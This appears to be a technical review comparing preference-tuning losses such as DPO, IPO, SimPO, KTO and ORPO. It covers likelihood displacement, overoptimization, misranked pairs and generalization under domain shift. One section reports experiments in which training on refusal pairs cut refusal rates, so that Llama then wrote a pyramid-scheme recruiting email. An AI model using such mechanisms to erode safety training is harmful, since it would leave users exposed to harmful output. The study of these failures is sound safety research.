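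SimPO's loss has no sharp cutoff. Its push on a pair is half its maximum strength when the chosen answer leads by the margin γ, and it fades gradually after that, as DPO's does. This conflicts with Bhatia and colleagues' argument that SimPO's drift is modest because the loss stops pushing once the lead reaches γ.

With their settings, DPO's push should fade much sooner than SimPO's. DPO's push falls to 12% of its maximum when h reaches 20. For a pair of 200-token answers, SimPO's doesn't fall that far until the chosen answer's total log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by about 250. If fading gradients were the main reason for small drifts, DPO should have produced smaller drifts than SimPO.

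The timing also suggests slow training more than a loss that has reached its target. When the supporting answer was the chosen one, Llama 3B's support took an average of 68% of training to get close to its extreme under SimPO and 44% under DPO. On immigration, support under SimPO was still changing at the end of the run. Bhatia and colleagues argue that SimPO's hyperparameters were not the cause, because changing γ made little difference, but they don't report changing its learning rate.

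### Changes inside the models

Two models could give the same answers for different internal reasons, and stance measurements would not detect this. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared internal activations after training with six methods: DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. To save computation, they froze the original parameters and trained small sets of added ones.

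Their simplest tool was the linear probe, a basic classifier used to extract a piece of information from a model's activations. For each pair in UltraFeedback, the researchers subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They then trained a probe to distinguish these differences from their negatives. High accuracy means a weighted sum of activations is enough to identify the preferred response.

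The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer. It also includes scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that a language model grades.

| Method | Learning rate | Probe, Llama | Probe, Qwen | Probe, SmolLM | MT-Bench, Llama | MT-Bench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 5×10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 6.45 | 7.39 |
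| SimPO | 5×10⁻⁷ | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 5×10⁻⁷ | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 5×10⁻⁶ | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 2.12 | 5.41 |
| PPO | 3×10⁻⁶ | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 10⁻⁶ | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 6.36 | 7.35 |

KTO made the preference much easier for the probes to detect, and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made the preference harder to detect in two of the three models. Except for ORPO, the methods produced similar MT-Bench scores on each model, so the probes detected differences that an ordinary benchmark would have missed.

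Sinha and colleagues' ORPO results are weak evidence about the loss itself, because they trained ORPO at ten times DPO's learning rate. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and a model damaged this badly could lose internal signals under any loss. They nevertheless present ORPO's weaker signals as a characteristic effect of its objective. ORPO performed about as well as DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both.

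KTO's result is more interesting because it had the same learning rate as DPO. Sinha and colleagues attribute the result to loss aversion, the heavier weight that KTO can put on undesirable responses, but their runs gave desirable and undesirable responses the same weight of 1. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO's developers also used equal weights in their evaluation. If the effect is real, it must come from something else, such as the shape of KTO's curve or its separate treatment of each response.

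The data may also have contributed. KTO trained on a version of UltraFeedback with separately labeled responses, and the researchers took each probe's examples from the version that matched the training method. They could run the same probe on the untrained model with KTO's version of the data to separate the effect of the examples from that of KTO.

They also used sparse autoencoders to find the feature in each model with the highest average activation before training, and tracked it afterward. ORPO weakened this feature in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. The method description contains an error, because the researchers give the dictionary size as 4,096 features but number the three they tracked 15132, 6910 and 10154, which are all above 4,096.

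Finally, they trained crosscoders, which learn one set of features from the activations of two models, here the same model before and after preference training. Each feature has two vectors, one for each model. If one vector is much longer, the feature belongs mainly to the model with the longer vector. If the two have similar lengths but point in different directions, training has changed how the model represents the feature. Most features were present in both models under every method. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO rotated many of these shared features, ORPO weakened them, and KTO kept them in a form that made preferences easier to read.

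These comparisons have two weaknesses. On Llama, the crosscoders for KTO and ORPO used layers around the 24th and 25th, while those for DPO used layers around the 13th, so some of the apparent differences between losses may be due to the choice of layer. The crosscoders for KTO and ORPO also explained only 71% and 69% of the variation in the original Llama model's activations, below the researchers' minimum of 75%.

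The study's best-matched comparison is between DPO and SimPO, which used the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy by about four points on Llama and Qwen, while SimPO changed it by no more than 0.2 points. However, training examples were limited to 512 tokens for DPO and 1,024 for SimPO. The result is still some evidence that SimPO changes a model less than DPO even at the same learning rate, as Bhatia and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that the two losses instill different values, because the probes measure how easily a preference can be read from the activations, and most UltraFeedback preferences concern style more than stance.

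## Failures the losses share

DPO, IPO and SLiC can all make the chosen answers less probable, damage a model by pushing it too far from the reference policy, and leave many training pairs ranked in the wrong order. If these failures come from the losses' shared reliance on the margin h, they are evidence that the losses are alike. But some of the failures change how a model behaves, and two losses with the same weakness may differ in how badly they fail and in which answers they make more likely.

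### How a chosen answer becomes less probable

The margin can grow even when both answers lose log-probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this "likelihood displacement", where training lowers the loss but the chosen answers become less probable on average. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

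A little algebra shows when it happens. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l). A loss that depends only on h moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, which changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

g_w·(g_w − g_l) = ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

The first term comes from pushing the chosen answer up. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and it is large when the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. For example, in a two-parameter model with g_w = (1, 2) and g_l = (1, 3), the chosen answer's log-probability changes at a rate of 5 − 7 = −2 and the rejected answer's at 7 − 10 = −3. The margin therefore grows at a rate of 1 while both answers become less probable.

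Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must gain probability. Razin and colleagues worked out which ones gain most when each answer is a single token. A language model picks its next token by comparing a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, with a stored vector for each token. The tokens that gain most are those whose stored vectors best match the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

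If the two tokens have similar meanings, this subtraction removes much of what they share. Suppose one coordinate represents negation and another represents plain one-word answers, with "No" at (1, 1) and "Never" at (1, −1). The difference is (0, 2), which matches "Yes" at (−1, 1) just as well as it matches "No". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the pattern can be similar. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component perpendicular to "No" that was about 20 times as long as the component along it.

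### "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether a model would make a statement expressing the view that the ends justify the means. The desired answer was "No". After a short SFT stage, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over another way of rejecting the statement, the probability of "No" fell at some point from 85% to 1%, averaged over the runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The training had made the model endorse the statement. When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the lost probability went mainly to other spellings of "Yes".

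The reversal was brief. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 points. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a version of "no" that begins with a space, which has the right meaning. The larger models also recovered. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", its probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to as low as 39%, but it had recovered by step 100.

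With IPO, OLMo-1B went through the same sequence more slowly. "Yes" had gained 50 points by step 25, but by step 100 nearly all the probability was on "no". In some other cases, the worst falls were much smaller under IPO than under DPO. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of the chosen answer fell from 99% to 95% under IPO and to 3% under DPO. But the IPO runs used a tenth of DPO's learning rate, because IPO was unstable at higher rates, so these figures don't show that IPO is safer.

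One reason to expect the same sequence is that, with only one training pair, every loss of the form f(βh) pushes the parameters in the same direction at every point. The choice of f affects only the speed. If the steps are small enough, DPO, IPO and SLiC follow the same path and produce identical models whenever they reach the same margin. They differ only in where they stop. IPO and SLiC stop at a target margin. If that target is small, they could leave the model at the worst point on the path, because the "Yes" answers in OLMo-1B peaked near the beginning.

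### Training on refusals and getting fewer of them

For longer answers, the similarity that matters lies in the hidden vectors. Let H_w be the sum of the vectors that the model computes along the chosen response, and H_l the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score has the same form as the gradient condition with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training. The derivation simplifies heavily by treating the hidden vectors as freely adjustable and setting every coefficient in the underlying theorem to one, although up to 31% of the coefficients were negative.

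The CHES score nevertheless predicted well when training would lower the probability of the chosen responses. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a model with DPO on each group. The higher the scores in a group, the further the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had earlier been suggested as the cause, did not predict the falls. IPO gave similar results on another dataset, AlpacaFarm.

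The most worrying experiment was an attempt to make two models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 requests. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. The two models being trained were already fairly cautious, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals.

DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For example, Llama originally gave two nearly identical refusals when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training on those refusals, it wrote the email.

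Razin and colleagues tried three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, replacing the pairs with human-labeled ones that each contain a refusal and a compliant answer, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

| Training | DPO, Gemma | IPO, Gemma | DPO, Llama | IPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
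| Original pairs | −59.2 | −73.4 | −48.1 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +10.1 | +28.6 | +20.3 |
| Refusal against compliance | +54.6 | +27.4 | +24.9 | +26.2 |
| Least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −45.9 | −27.7 | −29.2 |

IPO's fixed target did not stop the log-probability of chosen answers from falling. The researchers set the target to a margin of 50, which a model can reach if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 66 and the rejected answer's falls by 116. The falls were somewhat larger under IPO than under DPO, but they varied a lot between runs. Refusal rates dropped under IPO too.

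The last row shows that displacement can occur without its harmful effects. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen refusals still lost a lot of probability, presumably to other refusals. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is therefore a poor measure of harm unless someone also checks which answers gained probability.

The remedies are harder to compare than they appear in the table. Filtering kept 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch of 32, so the filtered models received far less training. The benefit disappeared once the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. The human-labeled runs used a fifth of the original learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶. That original rate was the highest that still lowered the training loss, and five times the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried in their main experiments. With a lower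 rate, the model might have lost fewer refusals. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic displacement is not universal, since many developers have used these methods successfully.

Still, the result complicates the argument that a loss can teach only the differences in its data. In the simplified model of stance, two answers that share a position cancel, so DPO leaves the model's position unchanged. But when the researchers trained separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of compliant answers, refusal rates fell in both cases. A dataset with no value gap can therefore change a model's behavior, and the pairs that look most neutral may be the most likely to do so.

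### Losses that counteract displacement

The theory covers any smooth convex loss on the gap between the two log-probabilities, including DPO and IPO, and also covers SLiC with minor adjustments. Razin and colleagues extend it to losses that add an SFT term or weight the two answers differently. An SFT term with weight λ adds λ‖g_w‖² to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability changes. In the two-parameter example, DPO with β = 0.1 initially multiplies the rate of −2 by 0.05, giving −0.1. The SFT term adds 5λ, so any λ above 0.02 makes the chosen answer more probable.

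The necessary weight, λ, depends on the loss. At the researchers' settings, IPO's initial push is 2,000 times as strong as DPO's. They chose λ between 0.1 and 1 for DPO but 1,000 for IPO. A developer who switched from DPO to IPO without raising λ would lose most of the protection.

SimPO weights each response by the inverse of its length. If the chosen answer in the example is half as long as the rejected one, it gets twice the weight, and its log-probability rises at a rate of 2×5 − 7 = 3 instead of falling as it does under DPO. If the chosen answer is twice as long, the rate is 5 − 2×7 = −9, a faster fall than under DPO.

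Razin and colleagues left KTO and ORPO for later work. The original ORPO includes an SFT term, which should help. KTO may offer a different kind of protection, because its push on a response weakens once that response has moved far from the reference point. Suppose β = 0.1, the reference point is zero, and training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 20 and the rejected answer's by 40. KTO then pushes the chosen answer up about six times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO always weights the two equally. The ratio follows from the formula, but both pushes are weak by that stage, so the protection needs to be tested by experiment.

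*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses unequal weighting as a repair. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. In the two-parameter example, the chosen answer's rate becomes 5 − 7f, which is positive when f is below about 0.71, and the margin grows at a rate of 3f − 2. At f = 0.7, the chosen answer gains slightly, but the margin grows only a tenth as fast as under DPO.

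The same trade-off appears in real models. On UltraFeedback's test set, Yang and colleagues found that g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs in a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, so reducing the push on the rejected response usually helps the chosen one. But the reduction also made the model separate the two responses more slowly on 81.7% of pairs. They recommend an f close to 1 and report higher MT-Bench scores than DPO's, but those scores don't show whether the models' opinions changed.

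In one of their examples, an UltraFeedback pair, both the chosen and the rejected response were the single word "Female." No loss that compares only the two responses can provide a training signal from such a pair, because the margin is always zero. An SFT term would still raise the probability of that answer.

### Overoptimization

Chosen responses often lose probability even when training is going well. If developers first fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its own output, so their average s(y) is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This value is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. Some displacement is therefore an ordinary result of learning, and developers need to know how far the model can move from the reference before it deteriorates.

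Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured this for DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts against the summaries in the dataset.

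For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the 6.9B runs that moved furthest from the reference policy, summaries were usually best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The researchers fitted the win rates with a curve that earlier work had used for RLHF:

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, and the curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. The curve fitted about twice as well as a quadratic in KL, and about as well as a quadratic in d. Its shape is therefore not enough to infer a specific mechanism that the losses share with RLHF.

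Model size had a large effect. The 1B models moved furthest from the reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none at 6.9B.

The evidence that IPO is more robust is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same β. The expansion by Tang and colleagues predicts this, because in the notation both papers use, IPO regularizes the model toward the reference about twice as strongly as DPO at a given β. A fair comparison would check whether IPO loses less quality at the same KL divergence. When Tang and colleagues made that kind of comparison, quality peaked at similar levels and similar KL divergences across the losses. *Style-Debiased DPO* found that IPO deteriorated more than DPO and KTO, though it used a nonstandard version of IPO.

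These results measure summary quality, and overoptimization affects values only if the damaged model also changes its opinions. A toy experiment by Rafailov and colleagues is more directly relevant. They trained a small network on a single comparison between two routes through a tree of choices, with three options at each step. The tree was small enough that they could track the probability of every route.

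DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to routes outside the training data, often concentrating it on just a few. But when the researchers repeated the DPO run with the same settings, the probability ended up in different places. So if one DPO model and one IPO model favor different routes, the difference could be due to chance. An experiment on values would have to train several models with each loss and show that the results differ more between losses than between runs of the same loss.

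### Length as an easy lesson

Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and models trained on their choices often write more than the annotators wanted. To measure how much a DPO model's implicit reward reflects length, Rafailov and colleagues had each model answer unseen prompts and predicted s(y) from the length of the answers. Length predicted it best in the smallest models and in runs that stayed closest to the reference policy. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference policy, relies on the simplest features that separate chosen from rejected answers.

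If that is right, a model learns length first and subtler qualities later, perhaps including an answer's position on immigration. Models trained with two different losses could then learn different things because the losses change them by different amounts. An IPO model kept close to its reference model might learn mostly that long answers are better, while a DPO model at the same β might also learn what annotators think. But the regression used only DPO's implicit reward, so it doesn't show whether IPO or SLiC relies on length to the same degree.

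Length also affects displacement. Almost all the hidden vectors that Razin and colleagues compared in Llama-3-8B had positive dot products, so a long rejected response produces a large H_w·H_l and a high CHES score. In the pairs with the highest scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. DPO may therefore displace short chosen answers while reinforcing long ones, which would make it worse at teaching brevity than verbosity. SimPO gives the chosen answer extra weight when it is shorter than the rejected one.

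Removing the length bias doesn't prevent overoptimization, evidently because length is only one of the features a model can exaggerate. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with a length correction, its length-adjusted win rates improved. But quality still declined at high KL divergence, perhaps even more than without the correction. In runs that stayed close to the reference policy, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

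### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Preference training often leaves a model assigning more probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model assigns more probability to the chosen response. Most of the preference-tuned models in the study scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, or 54% after correcting for length. A model that optimized DPO's objective perfectly would typically have reached about 98% or 99%.

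The score is low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer and an uncorrected ranking is biased against long responses. But even the corrected score is barely better than guessing.

The researchers then trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how each model ranked individual preference pairs. By the time the loss on unseen data reached its minimum, Pythia 2.8B had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order. DPO lowered the loss mostly by widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

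This happens because h measures change from the reference policy. Let c be the amount by which the reference policy favors the rejected response in log-probability. The order becomes correct only when h reaches c. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, DPO's loss on the pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the order switches. Answers hundreds of tokens long can easily have a gap of 20. If both have 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.1 per token is enough.

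The paper proves a similar result for IPO, but the losses differ in whether they would correct such a pair. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 and SLiC stops increasing the margin at 10, so both would leave the order wrong even if training fully minimized their loss on that pair, whereas DPO would eventually correct it. SimPO gives extra weight from the start to pairs that the SFT model misranks by per-token likelihood.

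An SFT model's value leanings can therefore survive preference training. If the model already assigns a much higher probability to a hedged answer about immigration than to one that takes a side, a DPO run of normal length may leave the hedged answer more probable, even though annotators preferred the other. This supports the view that the starting model matters a great deal. The differences between DPO, IPO and SLiC also matter less, because a run that ends long before the margin reaches 5 never gets to the point where these losses would treat the pair differently.

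Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better answers. In Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was near the reference policy, but as it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relationship between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward in DPO or SLiC picked the chosen response. A developer therefore can't choose between losses by how well each one fits its training pairs.

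### When a shared failure produces different values

Displacement, overoptimization and misranking all arise from training on the margin, so finding them in DPO, IPO and SLiC supports the claim that these losses are closely related. It is weaker evidence that the resulting models share the same values. The argument that DPO and IPO follow the same path is exact only for training on a single pair. A real dataset has thousands of pairs, and training on each one also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts. Razin and colleagues show that training on one pair can lower the probability of another pair's chosen answer even if the two pairs don't contradict each other.

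The loss determines how much weight each of these pairs gets as the margins grow. If the pairs with two refusals are the last to reach a wide margin, DPO and SLiC will train mostly on them in the later stages, while IPO will also be narrowing margins that have passed its target. Those late pairs are the most likely to reduce refusals. How much the results would differ depends on how long training lasts and how large the margins become, as with the population optima.

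The contrast is sharper for losses that don't treat the two responses equally. SimPO, KTO, ORPO and DPO with an added SFT term can raise the probability of a chosen answer when plain DPO would lower it. On pairs of similar refusals, the choice of loss could therefore make a model more or less cautious. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates on the same pairs, which is fairly direct evidence that the form of the loss can affect a model's behavior.

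Displacement could also explain why, in *Value Drifts*, DPO and SimPO moved neutral answers on immigration in opposite directions after training on pairs whose two answers mostly shared a stance. Similar answers cause displacement, and SimPO's weighting changes both its size and its direction. But the mismatch in learning rates alone could have caused the difference, and *Value Drifts* does not report whether the chosen answers lost probability. Measuring the chosen answers' probability under both losses at the same KL divergence, over several runs each, would show whether displacement moved the models' opinions and whether SimPO moves them in a different direction than DPO does.

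## Behavior on prompts unlike the training data

A trained model's answer to a prompt outside the preference data depends on how the training pairs changed the parameters it uses for that prompt. Two losses could therefore produce models that behave the same on every training pair but give users different answers to other prompts.

### Two models that fit the same pairs

Suppose the margin between two answers depends on only two things: how much more the first answer supports open borders (a) and how many more sources it cites (b). The model computes

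h = θ₁·a + θ₂·b,

and both weights start at zero. In half the training pairs, the chosen answer is much more supportive and cites the same number of sources, so (a, b) = (3, 0). In the other half, it is slightly more supportive and cites one more source, so (a, b) = (1, 1).

Any two positive weights rank every training pair correctly, so the labels don't determine how much each quality should count. IPO with a target margin of 6 requires 3θ₁ = 6 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 6, which gives a weight of 2 for support and 4 for sources. DPO has no target margin, and as its margins grow, it trains increasingly on the (1, 1) pairs because their margin is smaller. The ratio between the two weights therefore approaches 1.

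Suppose a user asks a new question, and one answer is much more supportive than the other but cites two fewer sources, so (a, b) = (3, −2). The DPO model has both weights at 5, so its margin is 15 − 10 = 5 and it favors the supportive answer. The IPO model's margin is 6 − 8 = −2, so it favors the better-sourced answer.

This disagreement develops late in training. At the start, when h = 0, each loss gives every pair the same weight, so θ₁ grows four times as fast as θ₂ and both models favor the supportive answer. The starting model can also matter more than the loss. If each extra source counted three times as much in the model's internal representation, DPO and IPO would both favor the better-sourced answer, early and late in training.

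### What the reference policy constrains

The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference policy only on responses in the dataset, so the reference policy may not prevent unexpected behavior on new prompts. DPO's derivation starts from a penalty on KL divergence, but that penalty is an average over responses the policy generates.

Two policies can have the same offline loss but very different KL penalties under PPO. In the three-response example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a policy with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same loss as one with 2%, 1% and 97%. If the reference policy gives the responses 45%, 45% and 10%, the two policies' KL divergences from it are 0.05 and 2.1. PPO computes its penalty on responses that the current policy generates, so it would penalize the second policy about 40 times as much.

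Even PPO computes its KL penalty only on the prompts it trains on. On other prompts, every method depends on shared parameters, and on training being short with small updates, to keep the model close to its original behavior. SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy, but this may matter less on new prompts than it seems, because DPO's reference policy constrains behavior there only indirectly.

### Worse answers and different preferences

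A low win rate on prompts unlike the training data can mean either that a model has lost competence or that it has carried a learned preference into a new setting. For example, a model trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries might summarize news badly by leaving out the main event. Or it might write accurate summaries in a chatty style because the Reddit annotators liked that style.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) and two online ones (PPO and GRPO) under this kind of change. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In the standard setting, they trained each model with SFT on a source domain and then on preferences from the same domain. They tested it on that domain and on a target domain whose preferences it had never trained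 on.

For summarization, the source was Reddit posts and the target was news articles. For helpfulness, the source was questions from an engineering forum and the target was questions from a cooking forum. GPT-5-nano compared each model's output with a human-written reference. On the forum questions, it agreed with individual human raters 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The table gives win rates on the source, then the target.

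| Training | Reddit / news, Llama | Reddit / news, OLMo | Engineering / cooking, Llama | Engineering / cooking, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% / 16.0% | 41.8% / 39.1% | 54.6% / 61.4% | 60.7% / 57.3% |
| SFT only | 59.6% / 36.1% | 43.1% / 39.0% | 60.7% / 60.1% | 61.3% / 64.4% |
| DPO | 89.9% / 58.1% | 40.7% / 41.7% | 60.7% / 61.5% | 60.3% / 57.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% / 51.1% | 40.9% / 39.6% | 61.0% / 59.0% | 62.7% / 58.6% |
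| ORPO | 61.0% / 35.3% | 67.3% / 54.0% | 54.1% / 58.3% | 53.3% / 48.1% |
| PPO | 44.3% / 59.7% | 48.2% / 41.7% | 55.1% / 58.1% | 61.0% / 58.2% |
| GRPO | 62.6% / 58.8% | 51.1% / 42.8% | 54.9% / 62.0% | 61.5% / 58.3% |

The ranking of the three offline losses varies across models and topics. On news, ORPO was 23 points behind DPO with Llama and 12 points ahead of it with OLMo. On cooking questions, DPO was slightly ahead of KTO with Llama and slightly behind it with OLMo. ORPO came last on cooking with both models, but with Llama it was less than a point behind KTO.

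ORPO's lead on news with OLMo may be weak evidence about the loss. DPO and KTO left OLMo's win rate on Reddit posts at about 41%, the same as before any training, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing from those two runs. When the SFT stage included news as well as Reddit posts, DPO and KTO raised the Reddit win rate to 87.8% and 77.4% using the same preferences. DPO then led on news too, with 66.9% against 62.1% for KTO and 56.6% for ORPO.

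Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the generalization gap, the source win rate minus the target win rate. On Llama's summaries, PPO and DPO have almost equal win rates on news, the target domain, but PPO looks far better by its gap, which is −15 points against 32 for DPO. PPO's gap is negative because PPO did worse than SFT alone on Reddit posts, the source domain. The target win rates are a more useful comparison for a developer who cares about new prompts.

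The training settings weaken the comparison further. DPO and ORPO ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, over 12 times KTO's rate of 8×10⁻⁷, and the researchers did not tune each loss for each task.

One answer to a cooking question suggests that a preference can carry over. A user asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavor or keep the dripping fat from smoking. Llama, after DPO on engineers' questions, explained at length how juices burn on a bare pan and can start a fire. Karouzos and colleagues call this an engineering persona and note that the judge often rates such answers as helpful even when they suit a cooking forum badly. But the example is weak evidence because the user had brought up smoking fat first. Karouzos and colleagues also don't count how often each loss produces such answers, so the losses could differ a lot in this respect and still have the same win rates.

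### Larger effects from the data

Changing the training data affected the scores more than changing the loss. On Llama's news summaries, DPO's win rate was 38.3% without an SFT stage, 58.1% after SFT on Reddit posts and 68.5% after SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news. The order of two SFT stages also mattered. SFT on news and then Reddit reached 56.4% on news, while the reverse order reached 35.2%.

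The largest improvement came from pseudo-labeling, which creates preferences for the target domain without human annotators. Karouzos and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to generate three responses to each target prompt. They treated each as the chosen response and the original human-written one as the rejected response. After SFT and preference training on these pairs, Llama's win rates on news were 78.5% for DPO, 83.0% for KTO and 82.4% for ORPO, compared with 83.4% for SFT alone. With OLMo, the four win rates were within about two points of each other.

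The losses perform about the same once the data cover the target domain, and preference training adds little to SFT. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it. These results agree with the study's conclusion that the adaptation strategy often matters more than the loss.

However, the test favors pseudo-labeling. Pseudo-labeling trains the model to treat the human-written response as the worse one, and the win rate measures how often the judge agrees. In a check of 200 synthetic pairs, the same judge preferred the larger model's news summary 96.5% of the time. Pseudo-labeling replaced the Reddit annotators' preferences with a rule that Llama-3.3-70B writes better than people do, so the high win rates don't show that those preferences transferred to news.

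### Less varied answers

Pseudo-labeling also made the summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between them. After SFT on Reddit posts, diversity was 0.46. Preference training on Reddit comparisons lowered it to 0.41 with KTO, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO. After pseudo-labeling, diversity was 0.07 or 0.08 with all three methods and with SFT alone.

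KTO's higher diversity might come from its much lower learning rate, which would have kept it closer to the SFT model. PPO had the lowest diversity in the standard setting, at 0.21, so generating new responses during training evidently doesn't guarantee variety. When the SFT stage used news summaries, diversity was 0.30 or 0.31 with every method, so the starting model determined how varied the summaries were.

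Giving nearly the same answer 16 times may be desirable for a summary. It would matter more on a contested question such as immigration, where a model whose answers varied as little would present the same side to every user. Such a model would resemble the optimum of a pairwise loss at a small β, which gives the majority's answer almost every time. But low diversity among summaries doesn't establish that a model's opinions have also narrowed.

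### Harmful requests of a new kind

Refusal is a better test of whether a preference carries over. A model can produce harmful text even before preference training, so the test mainly measures whether it does. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 comparisons in which people had marked the safer of two responses to requests about cybercrime. They then tested the models on requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag.

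OLMo's base model scored 48.2% on violence before preference training. Applying KTO directly to the base model raised the score to 76.5%, and DPO raised it to 58.1%, but ORPO lowered it to 42.7%, making the model slightly less safe. ORPO's SFT term may be the reason, since it raises the probability of the chosen response even when that response is only the less harmful of two bad ones.

This ranking did not hold either. After SFT on a mixture of cybercrime and violence data, DPO and KTO both scored about 65%. With Llama, KTO scored 70.5% without SFT but only 35.5% after SFT on cybercrime data, where ORPO scored 47.2%. Adding SFT lowered KTO's score by 35 points, more than the gap between KTO and ORPO in either comparison.

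The moderation service checks only for harmful content, so a rambling or irrelevant answer counts as safe. This may have raised the safety scores of models that skipped SFT. A higher score can therefore reflect a loss of competence as well as a preference for safety.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) measured several of these qualities separately in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started from one SFT model, based on LLaMA-7B, and trained it with DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety verdicts matched those of human raters 98.4% of the time.

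The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered at a low sampling temperature. The familiar requests are held-out prompts from the safety-training dataset. The BeaverTails and DataAdvisor requests come from other datasets.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
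| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

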